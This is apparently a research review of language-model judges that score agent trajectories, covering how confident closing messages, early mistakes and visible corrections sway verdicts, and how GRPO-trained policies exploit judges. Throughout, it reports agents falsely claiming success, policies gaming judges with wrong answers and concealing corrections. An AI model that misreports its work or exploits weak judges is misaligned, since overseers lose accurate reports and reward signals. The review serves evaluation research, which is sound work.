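Three judges then decided whether to accept each solution's reasoning. The wrong number in the middle made almost no difference. DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted 93% of solutions with or without it, Qwen3.6 accepted 98% either way, and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 90% to 92%. Removing the last quarter of the reasoning barely changed acceptance either. If judges gave extra weight to the latest reasoning because it came last, this deletion should have lowered acceptance a good deal.

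A wrong final answer, by contrast, made the two larger judges reject far more solutions, though they rejected fewer when the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer. The small judge accepted most wrong answers. The larger judges therefore seem to base their verdicts mainly on the stated answer and whether it agrees with the text before it.

Zhu and colleagues found that numerical errors larger than one wrong number in a long solution also had little effect on judges' scores. When they multiplied the numbers in clinical reasoning by factors of 2 to 10, the score fell by only 4% to 7%. It fell by 27% to 51% when they replaced steps with reasoning about another question or inserted such steps.

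If judges of agents behave the same way, a false closing message should be more convincing when earlier messages agree with it. In the headphones example, an agent that writes "eligibility confirmed" halfway through, without running the check, would give its final claim some apparent support. This is inferred from mathematics problems, but it suggests an agent could start preparing a good ending well before the last step.

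### When a late error deserves a larger penalty

A judge that punishes late errors more may be right to do so. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) tested how errors affect a model's own work by inserting mistakes into Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on school mathematics problems. A wrong number at step 2 cut the model's accuracy by about 15%, while one at the last of four steps cut it by about 52%. The paper attributes this to models becoming committed to their line of reasoning and losing the ability to correct themselves. An error in the last step also leaves no later step in which to correct it.

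A full test of how much weight judges give the ending would have to measure both the penalty for a late error and the damage the error does, which depends on the task. A wrong sum in step 2 of a calculation can be harmless if the model corrects it in step 3, but an unauthorized refund at step 3 takes money out of the shop's account even if the agent detects the mistake later.

### Evidence that earlier steps matter too

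The text before an answer can change a judge's verdict on it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges mark the same answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. On one set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%. Inserting true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and inserting false statements had a stronger effect. The results don't show whether early or late parts of the reasoning counted for more.

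Judges can favour early steps when they have to explain a failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) asked GPT-4o to name the decisive step in each of 39 failed runs of an airline-service agent. The correct label was the step where the agent gave up, on average 87% of the way through the run. GPT-4o named the correct step in all seven runs of at most five steps, but in longer runs it tended to look for an early root cause. In the same paper, telling another judge which convention the labels followed moved its average choice from 14% to 54% of the way through the run on one set of airline runs, and from 28% to 73% on another. That judge still did worse than a rule that always picks the last step.

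A judge's instructions thus partly determine how much it attends to early or late steps. Explaining a failure is also easier than grading in one respect, because the judge is told that the run failed. A model that readily traces a known failure to the third step of a run may never check that step if the agent reports success and the model is instructed only to decide whether the task is done.

Agent logs can be very long, which makes them harder to judge. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for models that score whole trajectories, found fairly stable accuracy below 4,000 tokens and a sharp drop above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than random guessing. Accuracy fell most steeply for judges that compared two trajectories side by side, probably because their input was twice as long. Position tests on five-step chains are therefore a poor guide to logs of several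 hundred steps, though the drop doesn't show which parts of a long log evaluators fail to use.

### What judges teach about repairing mistakes

*Aligning Agents via Planning* also reports that evaluators struggled to distinguish an intelligent correction from a blind retry, in which the agent repeats exactly the call that just failed. If an evaluator credits any retry, an agent can get credit for a recovery just by repeating the failed call. Some evaluators also treated more tool use as more helpful, which an agent could exploit by adding irrelevant calls.

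A judge with the opposite tendency, penalizing an episode because the log shows a mistake and its repair, would do more harm. Suppose the agent handles the headphones request in three rollouts. In the first, it refunds the correct $102. In the second, it refunds $120 and never mentions the overpayment. In the third, it refunds $120, notices the error, recovers the extra $18 and explains this to the customer. If the judge overlooks most of the harm in the silent overpayment but deducts points for the visible correction, it might score the rollouts 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. Under GRPO, the advantages are then about +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34. Training would make the agent less likely to correct a mistake openly and more likely to leave it unmentioned. If the closing message reports tool errors shown in the log, the agent would also learn to report fewer of them.

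A developer can introduce such a penalty by accident. In one prompt, Advani gave judges a checklist covering whether tool results indicated success and whether the trajectory contained any errors, refusals or hand-offs. A judge that applied this checklist literally would favor the silent overpayment, where the payment tool reported success, over the corrected rollout, which contains an error. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) prompted one of their judges with the opposite rule, that an agent has succeeded if it made mistakes but corrected them and reached the goal. Such a rule removes the penalty only if the judge can tell a real correction from an apparent one.

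### False successes that judges had to recognize

Evidence about closing messages comes from 9,876 customer-service trajectories by eight families of models, which Advani collected from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. Agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of their failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated telecom customer can check and change part of the system without the agent, which may discourage false claims, but this is a hypothesis because there was only one such domain. The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

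These figures depend on a program that labeled closing messages by their wording. It looked for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" for one label, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human for the other. Its labels matched human judgment in 91.5% of the 200 failures checked.

Advani's second corpus was AppWorld, in which coding agents carry out tasks in simulated shopping, music and payment apps. The agents record their own success or failure in a database, so identifying a claim of success does not depend on wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) claimed success. This count excludes two of the four agent designs because they always recorded success on finishing.

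The share of false claims among these failures was 88.2% on the easiest AppWorld tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. This doesn't necessarily contradict the expectation that training under a late-weighted judge would reinforce false claims more as tasks get harder, because these agents weren't training under one. On easy tasks they typically made few calls and then said they were finished, which looks more like carelessness than a response to difficulty.

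### How well judges separate true from false success

Advani then gave five judges 295 of the customer-service trajectories, a mix of false successes, true successes and honest failures. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict, and Advani converted the two into a failure score between 0 and 1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a judge's failure scores separate false successes from true ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

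The judges worked under five conditions. In three, they saw the full trajectory with a plain question, an instruction to go through it turn by turn, or the checklist. In the fourth, they saw the trajectory without its closing message. In the fifth, they saw only the user's requests and the tool calls and results.

| Judge | Full trajectory | Turn by turn | Checklist | Closing removed | Requests and tools only |
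|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.513 | 0.522 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

No combination reached 0.65, even when judges were warned that agents sometimes claim actions they have not performed. Sonnet 4.5 reached only 0.632 when it also received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions. A simple classifier trained on the words of closing messages reached about 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, so the transcripts do contain usable signs of false success. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.

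Deleting the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640. The average gain across the five judges was about 0.03, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse. With roughly 100 trajectories of each kind, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.04, so even Sonnet's gain could be due to chance.

Closing messages could still affect scores substantially. True and false successes both tend to end with a confident report, and if that report raises both groups' scores equally, the AUROC stays the same. The deletion shows that judges have trouble recognizing false success for some additional reason, such as failing to work out which actions the task required. Measuring the effect of claiming success requires comparing agents that make the claim with agents that don't.

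### What confident wording does to the verdict

Advani compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both, but judges rated the false successes as more complete in 70% to 82% of random pairs. The failure scores of GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for trajectories with completion language than for those that admitted failure.

This gap is a correlation, and the wording of the closing message can't explain all of it. The range of 70% to 82% covers every judge under every condition, including those in which the judge saw no closing message or none of the agent's text. The logs must therefore also differ in ways that affect the judges' verdicts. For instance, an agent that admits failure may have called a transfer tool, while one that claims success may have paid the wrong amount. Part of the 0.27 to 0.36 may also be justified, because Advani calculated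 it across a set that included true successes, which can also contain completion language.

In a small experiment, Advani took episodes in which an agent had failed and said so, and had GPT-4o rewrite only the closing message in the style of a confident agent reporting success. For example, an admission that a refund needed manual approval became a statement that the refund had gone through. The rewrites changed 11 of 45 verdicts (24%) when GPT-4o was the judge, and the same number when Sonnet 4.5 was. Because the tool calls and their results stayed the same, this is causal evidence that the ending affects the verdict.

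In those cases the new ending alone changed the verdict. With only 45 trajectories, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 39%. The experiment also lacked a control in which GPT-4o reworded the message without changing its claim, so it doesn't separate the effect of the false claim from that of better prose. About three quarters of the verdicts stayed the same after the rewrite, but an agent can still benefit from a confident closing that only sometimes changes the verdict.

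### What the gap would be worth under GRPO

In a hypothetical group of 16 rollouts, the task is so hard that every rollout fails. Eight agents admit it and eight claim success. The false claims score 0.3 higher on average, which is within Advani's range, and scores also vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average advantage is then about +0.45 for a false claim and −0.45 for an admission, so the update moves the policy towards claiming success.

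A false claim has an even larger advantage when it is rare. If only one of the 16 rollouts claims success, it barely raises the group's average, and its expected advantage is about +0.9. Training can therefore reinforce false claims even if the policy makes few of them at the start.

The correlation may exaggerate the effect of the claim, so the rewriting experiment is a safer basis for the calculation. Suppose the judge gives only a pass or a fail, fails every admission and passes 24% of the false claims. In a group of eight false claims and eight admissions, the false claims get an average advantage of about +0.35 and the admissions −0.35, so training would still consistently favor false claims over admissions.

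The 24% estimate comes from rewrites that GPT-4o produced without feedback from the judges. An agent in training gets this feedback after every group, which makes wordings that pass more common. The share of false claims that pass could therefore rise over time, at least while the judge stays the same.

The AUROC figures suggest that when some rollouts in a group succeed, the judge may only weakly favour them over rollouts that falsely claim success. When the five judges saw the full trajectory, they rated a true success above a false one in 48% to 58% of random pairs, and a false success above an honest failure in at least 70%. An agent that can't yet do the task would therefore gain more reliably from learning to claim success than from later learning to make the claim true. These pairs mix different tasks, whereas GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so the figures may differ within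 a group.

### When the last screen hides a success

The ending can also lead a judge to fail good work. Wang, Gu and colleagues built MobileJudgeBench from 931 runs of agents that operate Android phones. Annotators marked 492 runs as successes and 439 as failures. The researchers tested six judging methods with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

They then looked for the causes of errors shared by at least four of the five methods taken from earlier benchmarks when using the same model. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such errors. In 30 of them, the judges marked a successful run as a failure, and the most common cause, with 12 cases, was what the experimenters call last-frame anchoring. The agent had completed the task partway through the run and then moved on, and the judges relied on a final screenshot that no longer showed the result.

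One of the five methods receives only the last screenshot and a description of its elements, so it has no access to earlier evidence. But at least four methods made each of these errors, so at least three failed to recognize the success even though they had received other screenshots, a summary of the steps or a text record of the run.

Showing the judge more of the run seems to help considerably. GPT-5-mini recognized 61.9% of the successful runs with a method that shows it only the last screen, and 95.5% with a method that shows it every screenshot. The two methods also use different prompts, so the extra screenshots may not explain the whole difference. In a more controlled test with a single method, accuracy was 87.1% with three full-size screenshots and 91.2% with 16 smaller ones.

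Under last-frame anchoring, an agent would learn to finish on a screen that displays the result. After switching on a phone setting, for example, it would stay on the settings page or return to it. This adds a few steps and may even be convenient for the user. A more harmful error is what the experimenters call a surface match, in which the judge passes a run only because its screen looks right. Surface matches were the leading cause of wrongly passed runs with GPT-5-mini, accounting for 8 of 18, and they would reward an agent for reaching a plausible screen without doing the task.

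The direction of the errors depended heavily on the model. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 stubborn errors were failed runs that the judges passed. In 27 of these they overlooked a condition of the task, such as choosing the *nearest* car park, and in another 27 they accepted partial completion. The two models shared only 22 errors. Changing the model behind a judge may therefore change which endings it rewards, even if the prompt stays the same.

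### Comparison with the peak-end rule

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) is the best-known human parallel. In one trial, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked to choose a trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, which included all the pain of the shorter trial and more but had a milder ending.

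Advani's rewriting experiment has a similar structure to the cold-water experiment, since the episode stays the same and only the ending improves, but the causes may be different. People in the cold-water experiment chose from memory, whereas a language model has the whole transcript available when it gives its verdict. The ending is also where the agent reports what it achieved, and the judges in Taşaltı and colleagues' study reacted to a changed answer but hardly at all to the removal of the reasoning just before it. If judges of agents are similar, they give the ending weight because they accept the claims in it, and a false claim of success would influence them anywhere in the log.

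## Experiments on why judges miss early mistakes

A judge can miss an early mistake for at least three reasons. The part of the episode that the judge reads may contain no evidence of the mistake. The mistake may be visible but fall outside the criteria in the judge's prompt. Or the agent may have built later steps on the mistake, so that each one looks reasonable to a judge that accepted it.

Showing the judge more of the log helps only if the judge was missing evidence of the mistake. A better prompt can direct the judge to the mistake, but the judge must still be able to recognize it. Experimenters can test the two changes separately by using the same episodes and varying either how much of the log the judge receives or its instructions. Mistakes that later work hides are harder to study, because people first have to agree on where an episode went wrong.

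### Faulty runs and their clean parents

The cleanest test uses Mohammadi's simulated support desk. A script handled each refund request correctly in six steps, from verifying the customer to sending the reply. Another program then changed one step of a correct run and replayed the edited sequence, so the simulated desk produced every tool result. The original correct run is called the faulty run's *clean parent*. The test set had 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults, for a total of 400. Four of the faults left the reply to the customer unchanged.

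The judge that saw only the request and the reply, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, received the same text for each faulty run as for its clean parent, so it could not tell the two apart. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with those four faults. This share, its *recall*, is therefore not evidence that it detected them.

*Paired discrimination*, written Δ, exposes the problem:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

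A judge gets +1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean parent, and 0 if it flags faulty runs and clean parents at the same rate, no matter how high its recall is.

For example, the reply-only judge flagged 38 of the 50 runs in which the agent refunded an unauthorised amount, a recall of 76%. The test set contained the clean parents of 17 of these runs. The judge flagged 10 of these parents and the 10 faulty runs made from them, so Δ is 10/17 − 10/17 = 0. The reply did change when the agent stopped before resolving the case and sent a holding message. The judge flagged all 50 of those runs but also 17 of their 50 parents, so Δ is 1.00 − 0.34 = +0.66.

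The same model did much better when it saw every step and was told to check each one against the desk's procedure. The first four faults in the table do not change the reply.

| Fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
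| Refunds without the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops before resolving the case | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but with so few runs, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, almost half of its flags would be false alarms.

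The reply-only judge's recall differed between faults because the faults occurred in different kinds of request. The judge flagged 23 of 34 clean replies that announced a refund, but none of 50 clean replies that escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Its recall was higher for unauthorised amounts and skipped checks because these occur only where a refund is due. The judge could detect neither unauthorised amounts nor redundant lookups, so its higher recall on unauthorised amounts did not mean it was better at catching them. When Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software, recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ stayed at zero.

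In training, a judge that marks down all refund replies lowers every score in a GRPO group, so the effect cancels out. A judge with 76% recall on unauthorised refunds could therefore do nothing to discourage them. Scores would still vary with the wording of real rollouts, but that variation wouldn't show which replies had a fault that the wording doesn't reveal.

### The judge's view and the judge's question

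The step-checking judge differed from the reply-only judge in what it saw and in what its prompt asked. Mohammadi therefore ran all four combinations, with the comparisons and predictions fixed in advance. On the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was:

| | Prompt asks about the reply | Prompt asks for a check of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Judge sees every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

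(The −0.01 comes from a single pair, in which the model gave different verdicts on identical text.)

Asking a judge to check each step doesn't help if it can't see the steps. When the judge could see them, it caught most of the faults even with a narrow prompt that told it to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, 32 of the 50 lookups of an invented product, and 6 of the 50 redundant order lookups. It flagged none of the clean parent episodes.

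The mistakes the judge missed were bad lookups that moved no money, so in this test asking a narrow question mainly caused it to miss less serious mistakes. These could still matter in training, because an agent that never reads the right policy may refund the correct amount on one request and the wrong amount on the next. If the judge overlooks the bad lookup, its score won't discourage the agent from repeating it.

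A judge prompted to focus on the steps can also fail to check the reply. The step-checking judge missed 41 of 50 invented promises, although the procedure in its instructions forbids them. It caught all 8 runs with an invented apology that mentioned a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 runs with one of the three other invented sentences. In at least 11 of the misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its written reasoning and accepted it. When a reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, the judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

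Taking a majority vote over three samples of this judge tripled the compute without a measurable gain. None of the three samples flagged 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, so most of these errors weren't random ones that averaging could remove.

A smaller judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had the highest recall, at 99%, but it also flagged every clean run, so its Δ was about −0.01. An agent trained on its pass/fail rewards would learn almost nothing, because nearly every rollout in a group would fail.

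### How far the support-desk results extend

Mohammadi's perfect scores come from tests with scripted faults, two small models run on one workstation, and six-step episodes. Each faulty run has one mistake, and little of the run's later work builds on it.

The results were less clear when a model ran the desk itself. The 14-billion-parameter model handled 60 requests, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 episodes that the checker passed, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge, so neither was clearly better.

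In all seven faulty episodes that the step-checking judge passed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a resolution. The fault was a missing step, which is easy to overlook when a judge goes through the existing steps one by one. The convincing replies may also have contributed, given how judges respond to confident closings. The sample is small, the same model acted as agent and judge, and the checker can't detect redundant lookups or invented promises. But the results suggest that telling a judge to check each step protects less against false success than against the scripted faults.

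### Mistakes that later steps build on

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up in the chat directory. It then sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting is sensible after sending a question, so a reader who missed the renaming would find little wrong with any single later turn.

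To measure how well models find early mistakes, *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) collected 102 failed runs of coding agents, averaging about 52 steps each. Two annotators marked the earliest decisive error in each run, meaning the first step whose correction could have led to success. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was good (Cohen's kappa = 0.78). When the researchers corrected the marked step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue, all 30 succeeded.

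Their diagnostic system gives a language model the error message from the failed test and hides most of the tool output, but lets the model open the hidden parts. Its accuracy depended heavily on where the error occurred. When the error was in the first fifth of the run, the system identified the exact step in only 19% to 26% of cases, depending on which model it used. For errors between 35% and 65% of the way through, accuracy was 54% to 57%.

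Wang, Xie and Huo attribute the difference to contrast. When an error occurs in the middle of a run, a reader can compare the sound steps before it with the unsound ones after it. If an agent misunderstands the task at the start, the whole run rests on that misunderstanding, so there are no sound steps to compare. The system often picked the later step at which a flawed plan first appeared in the code. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but run length alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system found 55% of the errors in runs of at least 71 steps, slightly more than its overall 52%.

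They also report that 81% of the wrong answers placed the error too late, by an average of 14.5 steps. This is partly because, when the error is in the first fifth of a run, most of the possible wrong answers are later steps. The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence than the tendency to answer too late.

A judge that supplies a reward would usually have a harder job than the diagnostic system, which knew that the run had failed and which test had exposed the failure. Even with the test output, Sonnet 4.5 found the right step in only 24.5% of runs when it received the whole trajectory at once, which is closer to how a judge reads.

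### First errors and later errors

For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 trajectories as helpful, neutral or harmful. The tasks included web research, tool use and customer service. Of 20 models that labelled the same steps, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on did best, matching the human labels on 81.6% of steps. But it identified the first harmful step, or correctly found that there was none, in only 65.8% of trajectories. Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake sets off a cascade, which makes the mistake itself harder to find than its consequences.

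The gap between the two figures is weak evidence that early errors are harder to spot. A judge that labels each step correctly with probability 0.816 gets three steps in a row right only about 54% of the time, if its errors are independent. Locating the first error requires several correct labels, so the judge would score lower on that task even if early and late errors were equally easy to spot.

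The labelling rule also favours step accuracy. After an agent made a mistake, annotators marked every step that depended on it as harmful until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. A judge can therefore agree with annotators on many late steps while missing the original mistake.

Some early errors are easy to find. In the two sets of research questions, many first errors came at the first step, often as a malformed tool call. Such a call produces an error message immediately, while a misunderstood request may not. Gemini's first-error accuracy was highest on one of these sets, at 70.4%, although that set's trajectories were also short and often free of errors.

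The strongest closed and open models also leaned towards calling steps helpful. If such a judge assigns rewards to individual steps, it may give credit for an early mistake that it misses.

Telling a judge to carry errors forward can help if the judge is able to do it. Fan and colleagues had models choose the best of eight attempts at each research question. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose a correct attempt for 64.2% of questions when it marked steps that depended on an earlier error as harmful, and for 50.9% when it judged each step separately. Without reasoning, it did slightly better when it judged steps separately. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, which would make the difference with reasoning seven questions.

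### Evidence that was in the log all along

The study by Wang, Wen and colleagues suggests that early mistakes usually leave a trace, so better reading could help judges catch them. The researchers looked for the origins of 95 failed runs, nearly all of them by teams of agents answering questions. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

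That figure is early partly because the annotator, the language model Claude, was told to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. The study does not report how often Claude agreed with people following the same protocol, but people had already labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. The origin Claude identified was within one step of that label in 59% of these runs, and earlier than the label in 37 of them. In most of those 37, the plan or the list of facts already contained a wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the step people had marked.

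In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the same false belief. A judge that sees such a log may mistake the replanning for recovery.

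The study's annotator estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of the runs, but nobody ran such a judge. Still, contradicting evidence was common, so a judge may be able to find a mistake by comparing the agent's beliefs with what its tools returned, even if no single step looks like the moment when the run went wrong.

### When later steps improve the judgment

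Later steps can also help a judge, since the value of an action may become clear only afterwards. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* tested this by having judges score the same actions after seeing either the episode only up to the action (*prefix*) or the whole episode without a label for success or failure (*hindsight*). The episodes came from ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents control with written commands. The judges included JEV, a model that answers a question with a probability instead of text.

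In one episode, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug there cold, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. From the prefix, JEV gave the premature placement a score of 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. In hindsight, the scores were 0.60 and 0.76. Showing JEV only the immediate result of each action made its judgment worse, because a mug in a cabinet looked like progress. The score for opening the microwave rose only when JEV was shown that the agent then heated the mug.

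The researchers also looked at runs that succeeded from a point where the agent still had to clean, heat or cool an object. JEV's average score for the next action rose from 0.41 to 0.59 with hindsight, and five other models showed the same pattern. The increase could be partly because the runs visibly succeeded, which might raise every score.

A comparison within trajectories addresses that concern. When the question was whether each action had helped, JEV's hindsight scores were 0.36 higher for actions that achieved a subgoal than for actions that changed nothing. When the question was whether the task would succeed, the gap was only 0.05, because in hindsight that question has the same answer at every step.

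The same pattern appeared in training. The researchers added JEV's scores to the GRPO advantages of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, alongside an exact reward for success. The figures are success rates on ALFWorld tasks:

| Question to JEV | Prefix | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Did this action help? | 78.3% | 82.9% |
| Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 69.3% |

In the earlier study used as the baseline, an agent of the same size reached 72.8% with the exact reward alone. Hindsight therefore improved training when the judge was asked one question and harmed it when the judge was asked the other. When a judge sees the ending and has to estimate success, its view of the ending affects its score for every step, even though it is supposed to score each step separately.

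These episodes had at most 30 actions, and their later steps showed how the simulated household actually responded. They had no closing message in which the agent could misreport its work. If the later part of a log is mostly the agent's own claims, a judge with hindsight could instead credit early steps for a success that never happened. The experiment did not test this case.

### Agreement with people, step by step

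Newer judges come close to people on some questions about individual steps but are well behind on others. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 67,000 human labels on runs of agents that operate desktop software. The 305 tasks averaged nine subgoals, each depending on earlier ones, and the runs averaged 55 steps. Judges from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family received a whole run at once, including screenshots, and answered four questions about each step.

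The table compares the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with a second person who labelled the runs independently. The scores are macro-F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and gives the yes and no answers equal weight. A score of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Question about the step | Judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
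| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge was good at recognizing completed subgoals, which often leave a visible result on the screen. It was much less reliable at judging progress, which is necessary for assigning credit to the steps before a subgoal is completed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that progress can be ambiguous, for instance when an edit adds both a feature and a bug. But people agreed with each other far more than the judge agreed with them, so ambiguity explains only part of the gap. The paper doesn't break down the results by position, so it's unclear whether the judge did worse on early steps than on late ones.

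The judge erred toward calling subgoals feasible, and more reasoning made this worse. People considered the subgoal infeasible at 15.3% of steps, compared with 9.7% for the judge without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning. If a judge like this supplied the reward, it might penalize an agent that rightly stopped and reported that a subgoal was impossible.

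## Training runs in which a judge supplies the reward

Judges accept some false claims of success and miss many early mistakes, but a policy won't necessarily learn to exploit either weakness. It first has to produce the behaviour that the judge overvalues, and then receive enough reward for it. Several groups have trained models against language-model judges and measured the results with a separate check. Most of these runs involved single answers to mathematics problems or written requests, so they are only indirect evidence about long episodes.

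Similar problems had already appeared with human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade people of wrong answers. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the models weren't rewarded for explaining their answers well, so evaluators often chose "unsure".

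### More accepted answers, no more correct ones

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge. Average accuracy on 200 new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, but the judge accepted more of the answers to those problems after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. The table shows four of the pairings, all with the smaller model, before training and after 150 steps.

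| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |

The smaller model did not improve even in a control run that rewarded correct answers, where it ended at 32%. Its failure to improve under the 7-billion-parameter judge is therefore not evidence against that judge, but its collapse to 9% and 2% under the weakest judges is evidence against them. The larger model gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers but had no clear gain under any judge.

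The policies earned these rewards with wrong solutions that looked ordinary. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step is correct except the last, where 5 + 8 + 28 is given as 31 instead of 41.

A developer who watched only the training rollouts could have missed the problem, because rollout accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. With the smaller model and the 7-billion-parameter judge, it rose from 23% to a peak of 47%. In the four pairings that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the model giving its most likely answer more often, with little change in how often that answer was right.

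### Which weakness a policy exploits first

A judge can have many weaknesses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, set out to predict which one a policy will exploit first. A pattern can earn an undeserved reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates to get the pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = *N* × *p* × FPR

*N* is the number of rollouts per training step, which was 256 in their runs. The propensity *p* is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the pattern. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is therefore the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step at the start of training.

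Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a judge that compared each response with the correct answer in its prompt. They looked for 14 known response patterns that contain no solution, ranging from stray symbols to bare assertions that the answer is right. One judge had a balanced accuracy of about 97% on the model's ordinary answers but accepted a bare assertion of correctness on 90% of problems.

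The untrained policy produced only 19 such patterns in 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore added them to a short round of fine-tuning, at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and rotated these percentages across three starting policies. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it.

The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted exceeded their starting share by more than 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and in each the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The judge's false-positive rate alone correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in six of these runs, and the policy's propensity alone did so in two.

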